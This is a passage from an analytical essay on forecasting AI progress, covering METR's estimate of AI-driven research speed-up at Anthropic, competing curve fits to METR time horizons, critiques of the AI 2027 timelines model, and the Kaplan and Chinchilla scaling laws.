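Later estimates were mostly between 1.5 and 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls an estimate of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests of research ability were nearing the limit of the improvement they could measure.

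Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a ratio of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

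#### METR's estimate

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their report concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x, and the team was not unanimous.

The slope ratio is only one of several kinds of evidence behind this judgement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks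 is distributed, and METR found that most of these fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio also depends on which companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

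The choice of model dates also affects the slope. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access. Dating old models by public release and new ones by internal access would place the newest models too early and make the recent line too steep. If a year's gain of 29 points were plotted over 11 months, the slope would rise to about 32 points a year.

Readers can check only part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

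#### A jump, a steeper slope or both

Mythos Preview was a bigger kind of model, so its high score might be a one-off gain from size, after which progress would continue at the old pace. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading if you look only at the public models, although he was always sceptical of it.

Results from later models can help distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. Suppose progress stays at 15 points a year, a single jump adds 6 points, and an analyst fits a bend that starts six months before the jump. With new models every three months, the ratio of the fitted slope after the bend to the slope before it is about 1.6 when the jump has just happened. It falls to 1.5 after two more models and to 1.3 after another four, because later models fall further below the initial steep line. If the pace had changed, the ratio would hold steady.

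METR preferred a lasting change because Anthropic's newer unreleased models had continued along the steeper line. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This is good evidence against a jump with no change of slope, but it doesn't rule out a jump together with a smaller change of slope.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter fitted that combination by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models and allowing a jump at Mythos Preview gave a slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, so that researchers had time to use it, gave a ratio of 1.69. Both ratios are below 2 and inside METR's interval, but they are lower than METR's main estimate because the jump accounts for some of the gain that would be attributed to faster progress in a fit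 with a single bend.

The fit also depends on the class of model. On the same chart, dprkay found that the smaller models' scores had recently been rising by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be training the smaller models on the output of Mythos, in which case part of their faster rise comes from catching up to the larger models.

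In the end, dprkay guessed that METR was right about the current pace, but that the ratio had been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached about 2. A single straight line fitted to the data after October 2025 can't show this change, because it averages the slower and faster parts of the year. dprkay also acknowledged that all of these patterns might be noise, since the error bars are large.

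#### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began that year, responded to METR's report with a different objection. In this account, the speed-up of the whole frontier in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's trend did not bend until late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled as well. If AI assistance had accelerated the frontier a second time, it should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's bend shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

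Epoch AI's scores support the first part of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, and at nearly the same rate from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI's rose by about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by about 17 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. These rates depend on a few models, but the difference between the companies is clear.

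METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers is also what we would expect from nostalgebraist's account. The baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes OpenAI's faster progress, so any later speed-up relative to it is smaller.

Growth in an industry total can accelerate even when each company's growth rate stays constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

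nostalgebraist's reading barely affects the policy's first condition, since Anthropic's pace could have doubled for any reason. It affects the second condition, that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing AI research. Here METR's view has two parts. Factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's account of how the bend began. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

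METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. The evidence that might answer it is largely redacted. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Results from future models could help decide between the two explanations. If the cause was a late, one-off gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope or flatten as the gain runs out. If better models are speeding up the work on their successors, the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay's guess that the pace rose again during 2026 would favour the second explanation, but it rests on very few points.

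#### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The slope ratio can't settle this, because METR's interval for the ratio and its wider range for the overall pace both include 2. The 1.9 also measures progress only on tasks that a computer can check, while the policy concerns overall progress. Cotra's conclusion depends more on the policy's wording, which requires Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes, and requires only that AI's role be plausible.

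Small differences in the ratio imply large differences in how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from growing training compute, which has not sped up, so research progress must go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Research depends on experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in people's work has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in research. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the doubling is due to AI, she estimates that people's work would have to go 4 to 9 times as fast to start the doubling and perhaps 10 times as fast to sustain it, as new ideas get harder to find.

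On the same assumptions, and if AI caused the whole acceleration, a slope ratio of 1.9 requires people's work to go about 5.5 to 8 times as fast at the start, while a ratio of 1.4 requires about 2.5 to 3 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of people's work would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author thought such a speed-up very unlikely at the time, but would have cut the expected wait for AI that can fully automate coding from 4 years to 1.3 years if it proved real.

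## Choosing the curve: exponential, S-curve or faster than exponential

A line that bends once still represents steady exponential growth on either side of the bend. An analyst can drop the assumption of steady growth by fitting a different type of curve. In an exponential, the doubling time stays constant. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Analysts who fitted these curves to METR's horizons have got results ranging from a plateau at a few hours to an infinite horizon before 2030.

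### Why early data fit all three

The usual S-curve takes the function σ from METR's formula and stretches it over time:

h = K × σ(r(t − t₀)).

K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection, the date when the curve stops getting steeper and has reached half its ceiling. As a proportion of its current height, the curve grows at the rate

r × (1 − h/K).

A logistic S-curve's proportional growth rate is 99% of its starting value when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, and still 90% at 10% of the ceiling. If all the data come from far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost identical to an exponential.

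The table compares three invented curves that start at about one hour. Time is measured in doubling times of the exponential. The S-curve has a ceiling of 16 hours, and in the last column each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time elapsed | S-curve | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 doubling times | 3.2 hours | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
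| 4 doubling times | 8 hours | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 6 doubling times | 13 hours | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 8 doubling times | 15 hours | 256 hours | 40,000 hours |

After four doubling times, when the S-curve reaches its inflection, the S-curve is at 8 hours, the exponential at 16 and the faster-than-exponential curve at 29. All three values would fit inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours. The curves are far apart two doubling times later, but a forecaster has to choose one before then.

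Fitting the trend to many models helps because their random errors partly cancel out, but errors that affect only the newest models don't cancel, and they bend the line. When METR (2026) fixed its regularisation mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% drop is as large as the gap between the S-curve and the exponential after two doubling times. METR warned that its results were growing more sensitive to such choices as models became too capable for its tasks.

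### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve in an appendix and reported that its inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

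They also tried a more elaborate model, which treats a horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base part is what a model gains from size, data and ordinary training. The reasoning part is what it gains from learning to work through problems at length, and is zero for models without that training. When each part follows its own S-curve, the base part inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

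Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, each an S-curve | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, each a flexible spline | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, each an exponential | 2,875 |

In minutes, the single S-curve typically misses by about 5 and METR's exponential by about 18.

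#### What the errors measure

Squaring the gap in minutes between the curve and each model's measured horizon makes the total error depend almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add only 16 to the total. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% would add nearly 190. The exponential's total error over 15 models is about 5,100, and a single model 71 minutes off the curve could account for all of it.

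METR fitted its line on a logarithmic scale, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising the squared gap in minutes, the same quantity they then used to compare the curves. That gave the S-curve a large advantage regardless of its shape.

The last row of the table confirms that the fitting method matters a lot. When γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version of the base-and-reasoning model becomes METR's plain exponential, so its error should be at most slightly larger if both are fitted the same way. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks, not to horizons in minutes. The table therefore cannot be used to rank the curve families.

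The curves also have different numbers of parameters. The exponential has two, the single S-curve three and the pair of S-curves six, and a curve with more parameters can get closer to the points it was fitted to. Every comparison is in-sample, meaning the researchers tested the curves on the same models they used to fit them. Ge and colleagues concede each of these problems and call the comparison unfair. They think 15 models are too few to hold any back for a test.

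#### Staggered S-curves

Their theoretical argument is more interesting than the fit. They multiply k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, and prove that the product grows roughly exponentially until the last S-curve flattens.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. In the simplified model, each S-curve contributes a growth rate of about 1 before its inflection and about 0 after it. The product of k curves therefore grows at a rate of about k at first, k − 1 after one inflection, and so on down to zero. With ten technologies, growth slows by only a fifth over the first two inflections, which would be hard to see on a noisy logarithmic chart. Ge and colleagues apply this model to the history of AI, arguing that gains from bigger models and more data faded, reasoning took over, and progress will level off without another breakthrough on that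 scale.

The argument shows that a trend can look exponential even when every technology behind it is limited. It fits METR's data less well than Ge and colleagues suggest, because the growth rate of such a product can only fall, while METR found that horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem leaves that feature out. The theorem also doesn't predict how many technologies are still to come, which they leave to people who know the field.

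#### What happened next

We can check the single S-curve against later measurements. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR put Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 110 minutes and GPT-5, released that August, at 137, so the curve must have been at a little under two hours in June and must level off at around four hours at most.

One model had exceeded that ceiling before the paper appeared. On 3 January 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Ge and colleagues posted their preprint five weeks later without including that model. Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with the lower end of its interval above four hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's new tasks,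 more than six times the ceiling.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a list of plateaus that people predicted too early. Next come official forecasts that solar installations would level off, repeated year after year while installations kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but sees no reason why it should end when somebody analyses it.

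Ge and colleagues had said that they were only showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not making a forecast themselves, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps this disclaimer under a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their base-and-reasoning model did better than the single S-curve because it predicted no plateau before mid-2026. But METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November gives no sign of a plateau since then.

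### Four shapes that fit equally well

Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided some of these problems by fitting every curve in the same way. Moss estimated everything at once from the results on individual tasks, rather than estimating horizons first and then drawing a line through them. Like Nguyen and Fithian's model, Moss's lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The AI models' ability follows one of four shapes over time, and a straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

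Moss scored each shape on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to pick a winner. The dates were not close:

| Shape of ability over time | Mean date, one-month horizon | 95% interval | Mean date, 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
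| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from forecasters who use it to mark the point where AI could take over coding. Getting there from one month takes about ten and a half doublings, or nearly four years on the straight line and two on the quadratic, which keeps speeding up.

The three rising curves give dates for the one-month horizon that differ by ten months, less than the width of any one curve's interval. Any of the three is therefore adequate for a rough estimate of when AI will manage month-long tasks. The choice matters more for distant thresholds, and the S-curve gives a different answer altogether.

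Moss fitted a power law, which can describe growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the fit ruled out the slower kind. It didn't rule out an S-curve, because a power law can't rise quickly and then level off.

#### Replies from METR

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, pointed out that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer version of the task suite. He guessed that only the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period well. Moss merged the data from both versions and refitted the curves. Their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, though none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around Claude 3.5 Sonnet well.

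They also argued about the 80% horizon. Moss distinguished a "typical" horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length, from a "marginal" one, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks picked at random from those of that length. The marginal horizon is much shorter because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss had accused METR of reporting the typical horizon and so overstating 80% horizons about tenfold. Kwa replied that METR's fit includes both easy and hard tasks at each length and is closer to the marginal version. For what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's were about 110 (typical) and 5 (marginal). Moss withdrew the description of METR's method but defended the low estimate, assuming the recorded human times are correct.

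Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a model similar to Moss's, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times are only guesses. By his account, only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from real attempts, and he recalled hearing that about 60% of the guesses in one comparison were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon.

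How the horizon is defined can move a forecast as much as the choice of curve. The straight line puts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. Switching to the quadratic brings the typical date forward by a year and the marginal date by 21 months.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The best-known faster-than-exponential curve comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its timelines model predicted when AI could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Each forecaster gave a weight of roughly 40% to exponential growth in METR's 80% horizon and another 40% to a "superexponential". The superexponential started from a horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one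 before.

The time needed for n doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t approaches 45 months but never passes it. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, while an exponential with the same initial doubling time would double ten times.

This property greatly reduces the effect of other disagreements. One forecaster thought the AI would need a horizon of 1.5 months and another thought ten years, about 80 times as long. With 167-hour working months, the exponential reaches the lower threshold in 45 months and the higher one in 73. The superexponential reaches them in 29 and 37 months, so the gap is 8 months instead of 28.

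#### titotal's critique

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the equations and the code. titotal, a computational physicist, showed that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach infinity on the same day. The forecasters had treated most of their inputs as uncertain but fixed the 10% exactly, although hardly any number in the model mattered more.

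titotal accepts that a curve can be useful over a short stretch even if it breaks down later, but wanted a reason to prefer this one. The forecasters had suggested that, for people, going from one-week to one-year tasks takes about half as much extra skill as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because long projects have far fewer published examples than short ones. The forecasters also noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, that would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters dropped the argument. They also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, but a switch to a faster exponential would explain it equally well.

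The model also included an assumption that AI would speed up AI research. This applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times its 2024 pace. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30% since 2022.

titotal then fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data. One was the superexponential, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time. The other also bent upwards, but more gently. The fits were almost indistinguishable, and both were better than the curves in the forecast. By 2030, one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

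Another part of the forecast used an S-curve for a benchmark of machine learning research, with a ceiling the forecasters chose themselves. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had already nearly reached the maximum score. titotal didn't believe this result and took it as evidence that nobody can estimate an S-curve's ceiling until the data are well past the inflection point.

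#### The reply and the revisions

The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent their model. They stood by their main conclusion. They admitted that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought such growth quite likely, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also did not accept that a forecast should contain only what past data can confirm. They argued that a ceiling set by judgement was better for the S-curve than a fitted ceiling of 0.5 on a benchmark where known solutions score 1.0.

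*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a curve should have to match past data, and argues that titotal, who wrote the critique, is too strict in several places. Both sides have a point. A forecaster can reasonably add a mechanism that past data barely show, such as AI doing AI research. But readers then need to know that the forecast date comes mostly from that mechanism, and a curve drawn through METR's points to an infinite time horizon suggests that it comes from the data.

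The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) no longer relies mainly on time horizons, partly because people disagreed so strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Its main measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put uplift at 2 and assumed that AI would take over coding at an uplift of 20. He also assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, so reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would shorten this to 15 months. With this measure, the forecast depends less on the shape of the curve and more on the current doubling time.

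#### The record so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to February. Progress on 80% horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central model trajectory that matched the scenario's speed, but 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the group had published by mistake. The forecast could therefore look right or wrong depending on which version a reader had seen. Across all the quantitative predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

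The central trajectory also predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour maximum at 50% success suggests an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours, which would have to double more than four times in a few weeks to reach 120 hours.

That is a failure of the scenario's fast trajectory, and is weaker evidence about the curve family. An exponential that starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months reaches 4.7 hours after 19 months. The superexponential with the same start, without the extra speed-up from AI research, reaches 9.2 hours. The exponential is closer to what METR measured, but the two differ by only a factor of two, and the conversion from 50% to 80% horizons is not accurate enough to show which curve fits better.

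Other evidence moved the forecasters the opposite way. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this was less than 4%. They now expect AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

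Their methods again give different dates. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertain inputs. Extending self-reported productivity gains exponentially gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. I trust that date least, because it comes from the extreme tail of a model whose forecast had just missed. It also depends on METR's judgement about Anthropic, and most of the evidence for that judgement is redacted.

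### What can choose between curves

Knowing what drives a trend is more useful than fitting its curve more closely. As Alexander explains, an epidemiologist can forecast where an outbreak will level off from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it, long before the case count bends. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits, the staggered pattern that Ge and colleagues describe. The record stopped rising when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer at the time could have learned more from studying engines than from fitting curves to speeds.

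Forecasters can estimate how long AI companies can keep adding computing power, but they know much less about whether the next training method will arrive in time. *METR Time Horizons*, the early 2026 blog post that put growth at tenfold a year, based its forecast on computing power. It predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The forecast gives a reason and a date, so events can prove it wrong.

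#### Predictions about new models

A curve's accuracy on models that did not exist when it was fitted is better evidence for it than a close fit, because extra parameters can improve the fit without improving the predictions. Epoch AI has compared eight curves this way. The table shows how accurate four earlier claims about horizons have been.

| Claim | What it implied | What METR's measurements show |
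|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' exponential, March 2025 | 2.5-fold growth in nine months | About 6-fold |
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve, February 2026 | A ceiling of about 4 hours | Up to 27 hours by November 2026 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | A return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027 | 3.6-month doublings in November 2026 |
| AI 2027's central trajectory | 120 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Roughly 5 to 7 hours in November 2026 |

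The sixfold figure comes from a January note by METR (2026) on the limits of its method. Three of the four claims implied less progress than METR has since found, though there is still a year left for the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* to occur. METR also changed its tasks during this period, so the comparisons are rough, but the misses are too large for the change to explain all of them.

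The milder hypothesis of a one-off jump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate, also failed. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* that the data were consistent with it. At about the historical rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to a little over four hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, a third of what METR measured.

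These misses are evidence against curves with specific parameter values, but an analyst can always keep the same family of curves by refitting it. METR's original exponential was much too slow, but an exponential with a shorter doubling time fits the newer data well, and an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit them too. Predictions can distinguish between the families only if the analyst fixes the fitting rule in advance and counts each refit after a missed prediction as a failure of the family.

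#### Stated priors

When neither mechanism nor prediction settles which curve to use, the choice depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Moss showed this by fitting a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. When the model was fitted to all of METR's data, its estimate of that date was almost the same as the one Moss had assumed.

For people who don't trust any mechanism, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default, which predicts that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, he gets another seven years for AI progress, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. Counted from the speed-up in 2024, the fast trend would have an even chance of ending within two years.

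An analyst can publish a weight for each curve, as the forecasters did in August for each of their methods, so that readers can substitute their own. Based on Moss's dates, the chance of reaching a one-month horizon by the end of October 2028 is about 97% on the quadratic, about 60% on the straight line and close to zero on the S-curve. A reader who gives the quadratic and the straight line 40% each and the S-curve 20% gets an overall chance of about 63%. A reader who gives the S-curve 60% and the other two 20% each gets about 31% from the same data and fits.

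## Fitting scaling laws: same form, different answers

Analysts who agree on the type of curve can still disagree about its constants. Scaling laws for language models are a good example, because most researchers use similar formulas and AI companies have relied on the fitted constants to decide how to spend very large computing budgets.

### How large a model to train

A company planning a large training run usually knows its budget, meaning how many chips it has and for how long, and can rarely afford to train the model twice. It has to divide the compute between the size of the model, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the amount of text the model sees, counted in tokens. Researchers usually approximate training compute as

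C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 covers the arithmetic of making each prediction and then adjusting the model. With a fixed budget, a company that doubles the model has to halve the data.

The most widely used formula for the resulting loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team trained at DeepMind to test its findings:

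L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

To find the best size for a budget, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens when

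αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The best size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and size and data should grow at the same rate. The number of tokens per parameter then stays constant. Small changes in the exponent add up over a large increase in compute:

| Exponent | Model size after 1,000 times more compute | Data after 1,000 times more compute | Tokens per parameter |
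|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 155 times larger | 6.5 times larger | Falls 24-fold |
| 0.50 | 32 times larger | 32 times larger | Constant |
| 0.46 | 24 times larger | 42 times larger | Rises 1.7-fold |

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The exponent of 0.73 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly at OpenAI. The team found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger, and stopping training long before the loss levelled off.

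The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of data. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways. Tracking which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitting a parabola to find the best size for each budget gave 0.49. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to all the final losses gave 0.46.

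Hoffmann et al. concluded that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportions. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of benchmarks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

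The formula's own constants didn't quite support the rule. Before rounding, the fitted values were α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, so the exponent is

0.285 / (0.339 + 0.285) = 0.46.

At that exponent, the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with compute instead of staying constant. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula predicted smaller optimal models than their other methods did. They attributed this to their fitting method, which limited the influence of runs far from the curve and so gave less weight to the runs that used the least compute.

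### Why Kaplan's exponent was higher

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Training works better if the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and taken losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. Those losses were recorded before the learning rate had finished falling, so short runs looked worse than they should have. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of theirs had more than 500 million.

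Two studies tested these explanations in 2024, and both found that the falling learning rate made little difference to the exponent.

#### What counts as a parameter

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that much of the gap came from how each team counted parameters. A language model's parameters include embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both N and C. Their reason was sensible, since models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single trend.

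By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up about 1% of a model with 10 billion non-embedding parameters, half of a model with 10 million, and more than 80% of a model with one million. Leaving them out greatly understates the size and compute of small models, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

To measure the effect, Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula, left the embeddings out of the parameter count and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. With Hoffmann's constants, the exponent rose to 0.74. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49, as long as each model had a well-chosen learning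 rate.

#### How the models were trained

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then changed one part of the method at a time. They used more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models from 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent after each change. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

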